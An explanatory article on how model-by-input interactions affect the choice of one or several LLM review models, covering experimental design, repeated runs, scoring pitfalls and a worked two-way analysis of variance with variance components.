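# Model-by-Input Interactions in LLM Evaluation and the Choice Between One Review Model and Several

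## Why a model's average can mislead

Organisations now often use large language models to review code changes, reports, grant applications and scientific papers. The model returns a list of problems, a score, or a verdict such as accept or reject. To choose this review model, organisations usually test several candidates on a set of inputs and pick the one with the highest average score.

Sometimes the vendor chooses the models. GitHub, the code-hosting company, describes its Copilot code review as a "carefully tuned mix of models" and does not let customers switch, because it says a different model would probably make the reviews worse. The model still varies a little with the effort level. The default level sends code changes to a model that reasons for longer, and a cheaper level gives a standard review.

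A team that reviews code, internal reports and research papers cannot tell from average scores alone whether to use one model for all three. The model with the best average may be the best on all three kinds of work, or it may be excellent on code and mediocre on papers. To find out which, the team has to look at the individual scores behind the averages.

### The table behind the average

Evaluators lay those scores out in a table with a row for each model and a column for each input. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, calls this table the response matrix and treats it as the form every AI evaluation eventually takes. An input is the single thing under review, such as one document or one code change. A run is one execution of one model on one input. A cell is one combination of a model and an input, and holds one or more runs. A model can score differently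 each time it runs on the same input, so the useful number for a cell is the mean score of its runs.

The smallest table that shows the problem has two models and two inputs. Suppose each cell gives the average quality of one model's reviews of one input, scored out of ten, over enough runs to make chance negligible.

| | Code | Report | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 4 | 6 |
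| Model B | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Input's average | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A main effect is an average difference, either between models over all inputs or between inputs over all models. This table has no main effects, because both models average 6 and so do both inputs. Someone who knew only the averages would predict a 6 in every cell and be off by two points each time. That error is the interaction, the part of a cell's mean that the model's average and the input's average don't account for. It equals the cell's mean minus the model's average and the input's average, plus the overall average. For model A, this gives 8 − 6 − 6 + 6 = +2 on code and 4 − 6 − 6 + 6 = −2 on the report. For model B, it gives −2 on code and +2 on the report.

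The team gets reviews worth 6 if it gives all its work to one model, whether A or B, and reviews worth 8 if it gives code to A and reports to B. The right-hand column doesn't show this difference.

The tie also depends on the test set, which was half code and half reports. A team whose workload is 80% code would get an average of 7.2 from A (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4) and 4.8 from B. Any average depends on the mix of inputs, and a public benchmark's mix is unlikely to match the team's.

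Models can also differ a great deal without any interaction:

| | Code | Report | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Model B | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Input's average | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The two main effects here are that model A scores two points higher than model B, and that both models score two points lower on the report than on code. Together they account exactly for all four scores. For example, A's average plus the code average minus the overall average is 7 + 7 − 6 = 8, which is A's actual score on code. The average is therefore a good guide, and the team should use A for both tasks.

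Real tables contain both patterns at once. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The models come from a 2024 leaderboard and are old by now, but their age does not affect the arithmetic. Two of them roughly match the first table above. A small model of the Phi-3 family answered 3,253 questions correctly, and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 3,239. The totals differ by 14, yet on 2,158 questions only one of the two was right, Phi on 1,086 and DeepSeek on 1,072. Phi scored 92.0% on questions about the order of adjectives and 21.6% on geometric shapes, while DeepSeek scored 56.0% and 55.6%.

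Some of those 2,158 disagreements are probably luck, since two runs of a single model would also disagree now and then, but a 36-point gap over the 250 adjective questions is far too large to be luck. The amount of luck also varies by task, and an average does not show this either. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, describes a group of models that scored roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. On word problems about small tables of data, the models were fairly consistent on any one question. When judging whether arguments were logically valid, they were less consistent on the same question, though their performance varied less between questions. A single run is therefore weaker evidence about a given question in the second task, even though the averages match.

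### Opinions and correct answers

The scores so far have measured how good a review was. Many published tables of models by inputs contain something other than quality scores, and the two kinds of table are easy to confuse because they look identical.

In rating data, each cell holds the model's rating of the paper, so an 8 means that the model thought well of it. In quality data, each cell holds a score for the model's review, based on checking the review against known errors or expert judgement. A model can therefore score an 8 in quality data for a good review of a paper it rated poorly.

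*Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992), a teaching module on a statistical method from educational testing, describes a case where students write essays on several prompts and several raters mark them. An interaction between students and prompts means that the students' ranking changes from prompt to prompt, and an interaction between students and raters means that it changes from rater to rater. This case helps distinguish quality data from rating data. In quality data, the review model corresponds to the student and its inputs to the prompts, so a high average for the model is a sign of ability. In rating data, the model corresponds to a rater and the input to the student, so a high average is a sign of leniency.

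In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave seven models from different developers the question-and-answer sessions of 1,946 company earnings calls. With identical instructions, the models scored each session on thirteen measures, such as sentiment and political risk. They ranked the calls quite differently, with an average pairwise correlation of only 0.52. On a call by the retailer Best Buy, the OpenAI model scored political risk at 0.75 and cited the discussion of import tariffs. Alibaba's Qwen model scored it at 0.00, although its written justification also mentioned the tariffs. The two models differed over whether a tariff counts as political risk, and scores from more models will not show which of them is right.

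Boustanifar and Mansouri claim that a researcher's results depend on the choice of model. They are explicit that disagreement between models proves this but doesn't show which model to pick.

In peer review of research papers, model ratings can be checked against acceptance decisions. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each rate the same 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Gemini's median rating was 8 for accepted papers and 6 for rejected ones, while the other two models both had medians of 6 and 4. These are the same numbers as in the second table above, which shows a main effect with no interaction. In rating data, that main effect is leniency. If the conference set its bar at 7, the typical accepted paper would pass under Gemini and fail under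 Claude. Lowering the bar by two points for Claude would fix this without changing the model.

The finer comparisons suggest an interaction but don't establish one. GPT-5.4 and Claude did not differ significantly on rejected papers, but they did on papers accepted as posters and on those accepted as talks. A significant difference in one group and none in another does not show that the two differences differ. The F test for interaction in the analysis of variance tests that directly. The human ratings were more informative than any comparison among the models. Human reviewers rated the talks clearly above the posters, with medians of 6.5 and 5.33, but none of the three models separated the two groups. A team that cares about that distinction gains nothing by switching among these three models, and it would not have learned this from the models' ratings alone.

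Measuring the quality of a review requires knowing where the errors are. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 artifacts written by a language model: ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Reviewers' findings were matched to the planted errors by location and keywords, with each error credited at most once per review. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of findings that are real errors with the share of errors found. The model that had written the artifacts, working in a fresh session, scored highest on code, with an F1 of 40.7%. Reviewers from other developers did better on documents, scoring up to 42.1%. Over all 30 artifacts, the F1 of the model that wrote them was 28.6%, well below its score on code.

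This kind of evidence could justify giving code to one model and documents to another, but it is still thin. Ten artifacts of each kind is a small sample, and the reviewers differed in more than the model. They ran under different system instructions, and some saw the original request while others saw only the artifact. A larger experiment without those other differences would answer the team's question, whereas a larger version of the earnings-call study could not.

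Many evaluations fall between the two kinds, because another language model grades the reviews. Agreement among such judges does not prove that they are right. *LitReview Arena* (2026), which describes a platform for comparing machine-written literature reviews, reports that two judges, one from the Qwen family and one from DeepSeek, agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every dimension, including those where they matched human experts poorly. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports that model judges were also consistent with one another, but not with the human annotators, on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A judge's scores count as quality data only to the extent that someone has checked the judge against experts or known answers.

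Only quality data can support a change of model, because rating data cannot show that the team has the wrong reviewer. Rating data can still show that the choice of model matters, that a cut-off needs moving, or that a proper check would be worthwhile.

### Three questions, in order

Once the team has quality data, it can use its table to answer three questions in order. If the answer to any of them is no, the team can stop looking for a reason to divide the work by input.

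Some cells will always differ from what the averages predict, if only because runs vary. These differences are evidence of an interaction only if they are larger than repeated runs of the same cell would produce. If they are not, the model with the higher average is the one to use.

An interaction does not always reverse the ranking. If model A scores 9 on code and 5 on reports, and model B scores 6 and 4, there is an interaction because A leads by three points on code but only one on reports. A is still the better choice for both. Quality is a reason to use two models only when there is a crossover, meaning each model scores higher than the other on some inputs.

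*Can the better model be known in advance?* This is the easiest one to forget, and code review supplies the clearest warning. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, had ten models each review 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong and half correct. Seven lenient models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. Three strict models rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code. Invented figures within those ranges show what happens when an evaluator splits the inputs by whether the code was right:

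| Share of verdicts that are right | Wrong code | Correct code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient model | 10% | 95% | 52.5% |
| Strict model | 55% | 50% | 52.5% |

This is quality data with a very large interaction and a ranking that reverses, but it is useless for choosing a reviewer. To send wrong code to the strict model and correct code to the lenient one, the team would already have to know which code was wrong, which is what the review was meant to find out. Neither model distinguishes the two well, since each rejects wrong code only five percentage points more often than correct code. In the study itself, that margin was at most 15 points for any of the ten models.

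Luo and colleagues found an even starker contrast between two models on a set of yes-or-no logic puzzles. One model was right on all 122 puzzles whose answer was "Yes" and on none of the 128 whose answer was "No". The second did exactly the reverse. One would expect these results if the first model always answered "Yes" and the second always answered "No". Choosing the right model for each puzzle would require solving the puzzle first.

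The difference between code and a report is of another kind, because anyone can see it before the review starts. A group of inputs that can be recognised in advance is a task type. Routing means choosing the review model before any model has answered, so it depends on having task types. Questions about adjective order, where Phi leads, would count as a task type because they are easy to recognise before anyone answers them.

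## Designing the comparison

To answer those three questions, a team needs a table whose cells differ only in the model and the input. Several of the choices that produce such a table are hard to correct later, so the team should make them before it sees any scores.

### Every model reviews every input

In a crossed design, every model reviews every input. Teams often depart from this design without planning to, by comparing scores that models earned on different work. Suppose model A has reviewed only code and model B only reports. In the first invented table above, both would score 8, and the team would think the models were equally good and miss that each is a specialist. In the second, A would score 8 and B would score 4. A's real lead of two points would look like four, because code was easier than the report for both models. The team could not detect an interaction from either pair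 of scores, because computing one requires at least two models that have reviewed the same two inputs.

Crossing also makes the comparison more precise. When two models review the same inputs, the team can subtract one score from the other for each input, which removes the effect of that input's difficulty. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) favors these paired differences over a comparison of averages for that reason. The remaining uncertainty in the difference between the models comes only from the interaction and chance.

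Large public leaderboards are rarely complete. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses one for AI agents, where many combinations of model, supporting software and benchmark have no score. A statistical model can still estimate how large interactions typically are, using the inputs that several models attempted. But that estimate isn't enough to tell a team which model reviews the team's reports better. To find out, the team has to run every candidate model on every report in the comparison.

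A complete table can also lose cells during scoring. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) had 14 models answer the same 294 questions, spread over seven task types and three languages. In the first run, Claude Sonnet 5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Plus each got 248 right. Qwen hit the output-length limit on 12 questions and Claude on 4. Excluding each model's cut-off answers from its total gives Qwen 87.9% and Claude 85.5%, and Qwen becomes the best of the 14 models. The two percentages then refer to different sets of questions, and Qwen comes out ahead because more of its answers are excluded.

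### Inputs from the real workload

The mix of inputs can change a ranking substantially. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) added prompts in languages that suited a particular model to a leaderboard that ranks models by users' preferences. The added prompts made up at most about a tenth of all comparisons but raised models by up to 15 places. Hungarian prompts moved one model from 33rd to 18th. These changes were deliberate, but a team can also change the mix by accident if it fills its test set with whatever documents are at hand.

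The team can draw test items at random from recent work so that they represent its actual workload. If reports are only a fifth of that workload, the team can draw equal numbers of code changes and reports to learn enough about both, then weight the average for each type by its real share.

A team should not build its test set from documents on which its models are known to disagree, because it will find more interaction than its ordinary work contains. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of model-graded benchmarks, built one test set from questions on which systems' scores had differed most. The variance from the interaction between systems and questions was 0.474 on that set and 0.286 on MT-Bench, a standard set of chat questions. The sets differ in other ways too, but Anand argues convincingly that when questions separate systems well, the order of the systems also tends to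 vary from question to question.

The team should also write down its task types before looking at results. It could group sixty documents by length, topic, author, language or age, and with that many options some grouping will show a reversal by chance.

Each type needs several inputs. With one code change and one report, a reversal could reflect the difference between code and reports or some oddity of that one report. Relying on a single source can cause the same problem. Lee took all the questions of each task type from one source, so a model that did well on coding may just suit that collection of programming problems. Lee points out that separating the effect of task type from that of the source would take at least two sources within one task type. For a company, that might mean reports from two departments. Lee also had only 14 questions for each combination of task type and language,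 so a single question moved a score by seven percentage points, and Lee warns against conclusions about any one combination.

### At least two runs per cell

Suppose the averages predict a score of 6 for one model on one input, and the only run scored 8. The extra two points could be an interaction or a lucky run, and the table can't distinguish them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, another chapter of the textbook on AI measurement, explains that only repeated trials can do this, not more inputs. A second score of 8 would make an interaction more plausible, while a 4 would bring the mean to 6, as the averages predicted.

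The team uses the pairs of runs to estimate the run variance, which is the variance that chance adds to a single score. For each cell, the team squares the difference between the two runs and halves it, which gives (8 − 4)² / 2 = 8 in the example. It then averages the results over all cells. An estimate like this, for any one source of variation, is called a variance component.

An interaction between models and task types is easier to establish, because the inputs within a type act as repetitions. If A beats B on 18 of 20 code changes and loses on 17 of 20 reports, luck is an unlikely explanation even with one run per cell. A second run still helps the team find out why scores vary within a type. More runs will average out chance variation, but if the models' relative performance really changes from one report to the next, the type may be too broad.

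Repeats are needed even at temperature 0. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of each next word, and at 0 the model should always take the most likely one. Lee ran the full table twice at temperature 0 with the same random seed, and 221 of the 4,116 scores (5.37%) changed, 115 from right to wrong and 106 from wrong to right. The near-even split suggests noise, since a fault during one of the runs would probably have pushed most of the scores the same way.

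The changes were uneven across models and tasks. Gemini 3.7 Flash had none, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32 in 294 questions. Coding accounted for 73 and arithmetic for one, although both had the same number of cells. A team that measured its noise on arithmetic would therefore mistake many chance differences on coding for real ones. The changes also affected the ranking. Claude Opus 5 came joint first with 249 correct answers in one run and first outright with 252 in the other. When Lee counted only answers that were right both times, Opus 5 led the second model by one question.

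### Prompts, tools and output limits

A crossover in the results table can come from the prompts rather than the models. If a team writes its code-review prompt while trying out model A and its report prompt while trying out model B, A may lead on code and B on reports because each prompt was developed with that model.

*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) measured how prompts affect scores by testing six models on seven benchmarks with five ways of prompting. On a benchmark of medical calculations, OpenAI's o3 Mini beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% under the standard prompt. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude to 35.3% and left o3 Mini, which reasons anyway, at 34.2%. The final gap is well within the margin of error, so the result is best read as the loss of o3 Mini's 13-point lead, not as a win for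 Claude. Most current models reason without being asked, so this effect has probably shrunk since.

Researchers disagree about whether to tune the prompt for each model. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) argue for tuning because companies tune prompts before they deploy a model. They ranked five models from 2024 on eight datasets, before and after automatic tuning. The average rank correlation between the two orders was 0.23, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It ranged from 0.95 for sorting user requests into three categories to −0.40 for answering questions as a product consultant. Some of that reshuffling is surely due to chance, because the study ranked only five models and gave each a single round of tuning.

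The choice of prompts for the test depends on what the team will do afterwards. If it plans to keep one prompt and swap models behind it, it should test with that prompt. If it plans to tune, it should give every model the same tuning effort, on inputs that do not appear in the test. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) gave one model its best prompt and left its competitors on their defaults, and this alone changed the ranking. The models in that study turn text into numbers for search, but the same unevenness arises when a team that has used one review model for a year tries a new one with the old prompt. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites earlier work in which the best prompts did not carry over even between models of one family.

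A team can also vary the prompt. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) ran seven models on 12 versions of a labelling task, three times each, to estimate separately how much variation came from the model, the version, the interaction of the two, and repeated runs. Anand tested 14 models in three prompt configurations each and found that on MT-Bench, differences between configurations of the same model made up 55.7% of the variance between systems, more than differences between the models. On the set of contested questions they made up none, so the share found on one set of inputs can't be assumed to hold for another. Two or three prompts are enough for a modest check. If model A leads on code under all of them, the prompt is unlikely to explain its lead.

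Tools matter in the same way. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with 17 models running under six harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and runs it in a loop. The interaction between models and harnesses had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. The leaderboard's published error margins, which reflect only repeated runs, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Once Messing included tasks and harnesses as sources of error, the margins overlapped for all 16 pairs. A team that tests one model inside a coding assistant and another through a plain programming interface is comparing two combinations of model and harness.

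Output limits need the same care, because a limit that is high enough for one model can cut off another whose reasoning is longer. Lee allowed 8,192 tokens (fragments of words) for most tasks and 32,768 for coding, and Qwen still hit the limit a dozen times.

### Something to grade the reviews against

Planted errors are the easiest reference standard to produce in quantity, and the team knows exactly where they are. But documents also contain errors that nobody planted. When a reviewer in Song's experiment found a genuine flaw of this kind, the scoring counted it as a false alarm.

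How findings are matched to errors can itself create an interaction. Song's documents and answer key were in Korean, and the scoring relied partly on shared keywords. In the first round, the model that had written the documents produced 20 of its 30 reviews in English, while the other reviewers wrote mostly in Korean. The keyword matching may have lowered that model's score. The model may also have had an advantage, because it had planted the errors, according to Song's logs. Nobody audited the matches by hand. A team can guard against matching errors by hand-checking a sample of matches from every model and task type.

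Expert grades measure qualities that planted errors do not, such as whether a finding is important. But expert grading is expensive, and experts disagree with each other. On one set of news summaries, Anand found experts less consistent than model judges. The experts should not know which model wrote which review, and at least two should grade some of the same reviews so the team can measure how much they disagree.

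Later outcomes, such as bugs that users report after a release, come closest to what the team cares about, but they take months to arrive and include only the errors that someone noticed. Old documents with known outcomes avoid the wait, but a model's training data may include them. Lee raises this problem for coding questions that were already public when developers trained most of the models. If only some models had memorised the answers, their higher scores would look like greater ability.

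For a first comparison, planted errors in real documents are probably the best choice, with expert grades on a subset to check that the same models do best on both measures.

### Numbers of inputs and runs

Messing recommends running a small crossed pilot, then calculating how precise various larger designs would be. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as this approach for the same number of calls. Messing was estimating a model's overall accuracy, where the difficulty of the sampled questions adds to the error. In a crossed comparison that difficulty cancels out, so new inputs still have an advantage over new runs, but a smaller one.

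Suppose a pilot with ten code changes and ten reports, two runs each, gives an interaction variance of 1 within a task type and a run variance of 2, on a ten-point scale. For one task type, the variance of the difference between two models' averages is then

2 × (interaction variance ÷ inputs + run variance ÷ (inputs × runs)).

This is Anand's formula without its terms for judges. With 20 inputs and two runs it gives 2 × (1/20 + 2/40) = 0.2, and the standard error is the square root, 0.45. A measured difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 0.88 points, to be significant at the usual 5% level. That is not yet a good design for finding a real difference of 0.88, because half the time the measured value would fall below the threshold. For an 80% chance of detection, the real difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. If the team wants that chance for a difference of one point,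 it needs:

| Runs per cell | Inputs per task type | Reviews per model and task type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 48 |
| 2 | 32 | 64 |
| 4 | 24 | 96 |

More runs can't bring the number of inputs needed below 16, because they don't reduce the interaction. A single run on many inputs requires the fewest reviews, and Anand reached the same result for ranking systems at every budget examined. But with only one run, the team can't separate the interaction from chance, and a second run adds only 16 reviews per model and type. Two runs may even be cheaper overall if an expert has to prepare an answer key for each input, since the team then needs 32 keys instead of 48.

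The pilot gives only rough estimates of the variances. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) split 99 programming problems at random into two halves. Even with five runs per problem, scores on one half differed from scores on the other by 7.64 percentage points, mostly because the halves contained different problems. The team should therefore repeat the calculation with larger variances. If both variances are twice as large as estimated, it needs 63 inputs with two runs each instead of 32.

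### Failures that look like results

Finding broken calls also takes the least work in a pilot, and such calls can produce plausible tables. Anand had judges score every answer three times through a gateway, a service that passes requests on to model providers. For 99.8% of the repeats, the gateway initially returned a stored copy of an earlier response, so the variance between runs was zero and the judges looked perfectly consistent. In a comparison of review models, the same fault would make every chance deviation look like an interaction.

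Identical responses may mean that the model didn't run again, but a model can also give the same short answer twice, so Anand relied on the identifier attached to each response. Matching scores can also come from separate runs. In Lee's data, Gemini 3.7 Flash got the same score on every question in both runs, but its response times and charges differed, as they would if the model had really run twice.

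Anand also lost answers because token budgets were too small. Some judges were models that reason before they answer, and when the budget was just large enough for a score, they returned empty text with no error message. With longer prompts, one judge failed so often that Anand had to drop it, along with 12 of 50 questions. Such blanks are concentrated in one model and may become more common as inputs get longer, so if the team scores them as zero, that model will seem to be bad at long reports.

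Truncated answers are harder to spot. One of Messing's five prompts for the knowledge test did not tell the model to reply with a letter, and many responses hit the length limit before giving an answer. Messing excluded that prompt, and differences among the remaining prompts explained 2.7% of the error variance. If Messing had kept it and counted the unfinished answers as wrong, the share would have been 70%. Signs of truncation include a score that drops sharply under one prompt or for one model, and outputs that end exactly at the length limit.

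In Song's experiment, 14 calls timed out, crashed or returned unreadable output, and the original scoring treated them as reviews with no findings. Eight of them were in the condition where Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed documents without seeing the original request. Removing the failures raised that condition's F1 from 24.6% to 27.0%, and the apparent benefit of not showing the model the request grew from 0.9 points to 3.0. A cluster of reviews with no findings can be a sign of failed calls, but a genuine review can also find nothing, and the score alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

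Lee's remedy was to store a status next to every score. Lee counted unusable answers and answers that hit the length limit as wrong and kept them in the total. Lee retried calls that failed for technical reasons up to three times and left them blank if every retry failed, which happened for 3 of 8,232 calls. The team should set these rules in advance because they can change which model ranks first. Across the seven scoring variants that Lee tried on the full set of models, four different models came first or tied for first.

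## Computing the analysis of variance

The analysis of variance treats every score in a crossed table as the sum of five parts:

score = grand mean + model effect + input effect + interaction + run error.

The grand mean is the average of all the scores. A model effect is a model's average minus the grand mean, and an input effect is an input's average minus the grand mean. Subtracting all three from a cell's mean leaves the interaction. The run error is the distance between a single run and its cell's mean. For run k of model i on input j, statisticians write this as

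yᵢⱼₖ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + (αβ)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ.

### A worked example

Suppose a team tests three models on two code changes and two reports. It runs each model twice on every input, and an expert scores the 24 reviews out of ten. To keep the arithmetic simple, the two runs in each cell lie 0.5 above and 0.5 below the cell's mean, so model A's two reviews of the first code change scored 8.5 and 7.5. The cell means are:

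| | Code 1 | Code 2 | Report 1 | Report 2 | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Model B | 5 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Model C | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Input's average | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |

The model effects are +0.5, +0.5 and −1, and the input effects are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. The interaction for model A on the first code change is 8 − 6 − 6 + 5.5 = +1.5. The same subtraction in every cell gives:

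| | Code 1 | Code 2 | Report 1 | Report 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Model B | −1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Next, the team squares each part and adds up the squares over all 24 scores. Each model has eight scores, so its squared effect is added eight times. Each squared input effect is added six times, and each squared interaction twice.

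- Models: 8 × (0.5² + 0.5² + 1²) = 12
- Inputs: 6 × (4 × 0.5²) = 6
- Interaction: 2 × (8 × 1.5²) = 36
- Run error: 24 × 0.5² = 6

These sums of squares total 60, which is also the sum of the squared distances of the 24 scores from 5.5. The two totals are equal because every cell has the same number of runs.

A sum of squares tends to grow with the number of values in it, so the team divides each one by its degrees of freedom to get a mean square. The degrees of freedom are the number of those values that can vary freely. The three model effects must sum to zero, so any two determine the third, which leaves 2 degrees of freedom. By the same reasoning, the inputs have 3, the interaction has 2 × 3 = 6, and the runs have 12, one for each cell.

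| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Input | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Interaction | 36 | 6 | 6 |
| Run error | 6 | 12 | 0.5 |
| Total | 60 | 23 | |

If there were no interaction, the interaction mean square would reflect only chance differences between runs and would be about as large as the run error mean square. The F test divides the interaction mean square by the run error mean square. Here F = 6/0.5 = 12. Chance alone would produce a ratio at least that large in about two tables out of 10,000 (p = 0.0002), which is strong evidence that the interaction is real.

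This test assumes that the run errors are independent, roughly normal and about equally large in every cell, so pass-or-fail scores need a different treatment. According to *Analysis of two factor experiments*, a set of University of Toronto course notes, the error term is too small if the repeats are only repeated measurements of the same thing. Each repeat therefore has to be a separate review rather than a second grade for the same review. The notes also describe a stricter design that repeats the whole experiment, for example on another day. A team could use this design if it is worried about a provider changing its model from week to week.

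### These four inputs, or others like them

The model mean square in the table is 6. To test whether the models differ in average quality, the team has to divide it by another quantity, and the right divisor depends on what the team wants to conclude.

If the team cares only about these four inputs, it divides by the run error, which gives F = 6/0.5 = 12 and p of about 0.001. The team would very probably see Model C's lower average again if it reran the three models on the same documents.

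More often, the four inputs represent future work. The divisor is then the interaction mean square, so F = 6/6 = 1 and p is about 0.42. The table gives no evidence that the models' averages would differ over the wider population of inputs.

The second divisor accounts for the mix of inputs the team happened to draw. A sample of three code changes and one report, for example, would have raised A's average from 6 to about 6.75. Rerunning the same four inputs would not reveal this uncertainty, because every rerun would have the same mix.

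Statisticians call the inputs fixed when the ones in the table are the only ones of interest, and random when they are a sample from a larger population. The distinction changes the expected mean squares, the values that the mean squares would have on average if the team could repeat the experiment many times. With three models, four inputs and two runs, they are:

| Mean square | Inputs fixed | Inputs random |
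|---|---|---|
| Model | R + 8M | R + 2I + 8M |
| Input | R + 6N | R + 2I + 6N |
| Interaction | R + 2I | R + 2I |
| Run error | R | R |

R is the run variance, and M, N and I are the variances of the model effects, input effects and interactions. The divisor in a test should have the same expected value as the mean square being tested, apart from the term for the effect under test. For the model effect, the divisor is the run-error mean square when the inputs are fixed and the interaction mean square when they are random. Both the Toronto notes and Purdue University's *Factorial Experiment with Random Effects*, a statistics lecture, show that the divisor is the same whether the models are fixed or random.

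Treating inputs as fixed or random has a large effect on any comparison between two models. A's average is 1.5 points above C's. The standard error of that difference is the square root of 2 × divisor ÷ 8, which is 0.35 points with fixed inputs and 1.22 with random ones. The 95% interval for A's lead is 0.7 to 2.3 points with fixed inputs and −1.5 to 4.5 with random ones.

The standard error of 1.22 is an average over all pairs of models, which differ considerably here. A's leads over C on the four inputs are 3, 3, 0 and 0, while its leads over B are 3, 3, −3 and −3. Calculated from each pair's own four differences, the standard error is 0.87 for A against C and 1.73 for A against B. A team that has narrowed its choice to two models should use the differences between those two, although with only four inputs the interval for A against C still includes zero.

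Brennan illustrates the choice between fixed and random with an investigator who would repeat a writing test with new raters but the same essay prompts, which makes the prompts fixed. A team can classify its inputs the same way, by whether it would reuse them. A company that checks the same twelve contract templates every quarter has fixed inputs, and one that reviews new code every day has random ones.

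Many teams fall between the two, because they know that next month's work will contain both code and reports but don't know which code or which reports. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) uses this kind of design to analyse essays by 30 learners of Chinese, who each wrote two stories and two email replies. It treats the two task types as fixed, since every version of the exam would contain both, and the prompts within each type as random.

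In the worked table, this approach splits the interaction by task type. The difference between code and reports accounts for the interaction's entire sum of squares of 36, with 2 degrees of freedom. The other 4 degrees of freedom, for differences between inputs of the same type, have a sum of squares of zero, because A leads B by exactly 3 points on both code changes and trails by exactly 3 on both reports. Because there is no interaction within types, the divisor for the model effect is again the run error, and F is again 12. So C is worse on average for a workload that is half code and half reports. A real table would have some interaction within each type, which would raise the divisor and lower F.

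The F of 1 is therefore correct, but it applies to a very broad question in which even the mix of code and reports is random. A team that knows its mix should use it in the analysis.

### Variance components

The expected mean squares also let the team estimate how much variance each source adds to a single score. It sets each observed mean square equal to its expected value with random inputs and solves for the unknowns, starting from the bottom of the table:

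- Run error: 0.5
- Interaction: (6 − 0.5) / 2 = 2.75
- Input: (2 − 6) / 6 = −0.67
- Model: (6 − 6) / 8 = 0

The square roots of these variances are easier to interpret because they are in points. The standard deviation is 1.66 points for the interaction and 0.71 points for the runs, so the effect of pairing a particular model with a particular input is typically more than twice as large as the random variation between runs.

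The estimate for models is zero even though their averages range from 4.5 to 6. With this much interaction and only four inputs, three equally good models would typically have averages that far apart.

The planning formula for the difference between two models gives the same standard error as the random case when these components are used. With four inputs and two runs per input, the variance of the difference is 2 × (2.75/4 + 0.5/8) = 1.5, so the standard error is 1.22.

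Estimates from a table this small are very imprecise. Shavelson and Webb's review of the method, *Generalizability Theory: 1973–1980* (1981), describes estimated variance components as its Achilles heel. Their formula for a component's sampling variance squares each mean square used to estimate the component, divides each result by that mean square's degrees of freedom, adds these up, and multiplies the sum by 2/c², where c is the number the team divided by to get the component. For the interaction, c is 2, so the sampling variance is (2/4) × (6²/6 + 0.5²/12) = 3.01. The estimate of 2.75 therefore has a standard error of 1.7.

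An interval of two standard errors on either side of the estimate would include negative values, which a variance can't have. Satterthwaite's approximation, which the Purdue lecture works through, avoids this and gives a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 16. The interaction's standard deviation could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 4 points. The F test showed convincingly that the interaction exists, but the team still knows little about its size. Only more inputs or more models would narrow the interval much, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the interaction's 6 degrees of freedom.

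### When an estimate is negative

Subtracting one mean square from another can give a negative estimate of a variance, even though a variance itself can't be negative. The Purdue lecture gives a standard manufacturing example in which three operators each measured 20 parts twice. The interaction mean square was 0.71 and the error mean square was 0.99, so the estimated interaction variance was (0.71 − 0.99) / 2 = −0.14. The operators' disagreements about particular parts were no larger than the differences between two measurements by the same operator. In a comparison of review models, that result would favour using one model for everything.

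Shavelson and Webb give two causes of negative estimates, sampling error and a statistical model that doesn't fit the data. The SAS manual *The VARCOMP Procedure* also lists outliers. The estimate of −0.67 for inputs in the worked table probably reflects a poor fit. The formula assumes that each cell's interaction is independent of the others. If they were independent, large interactions would push some inputs' averages up and others' down. But A is strong on the inputs where B is weak, so their interactions cancel on every input, and the four input averages are closer together than they would be if the interactions were independent.

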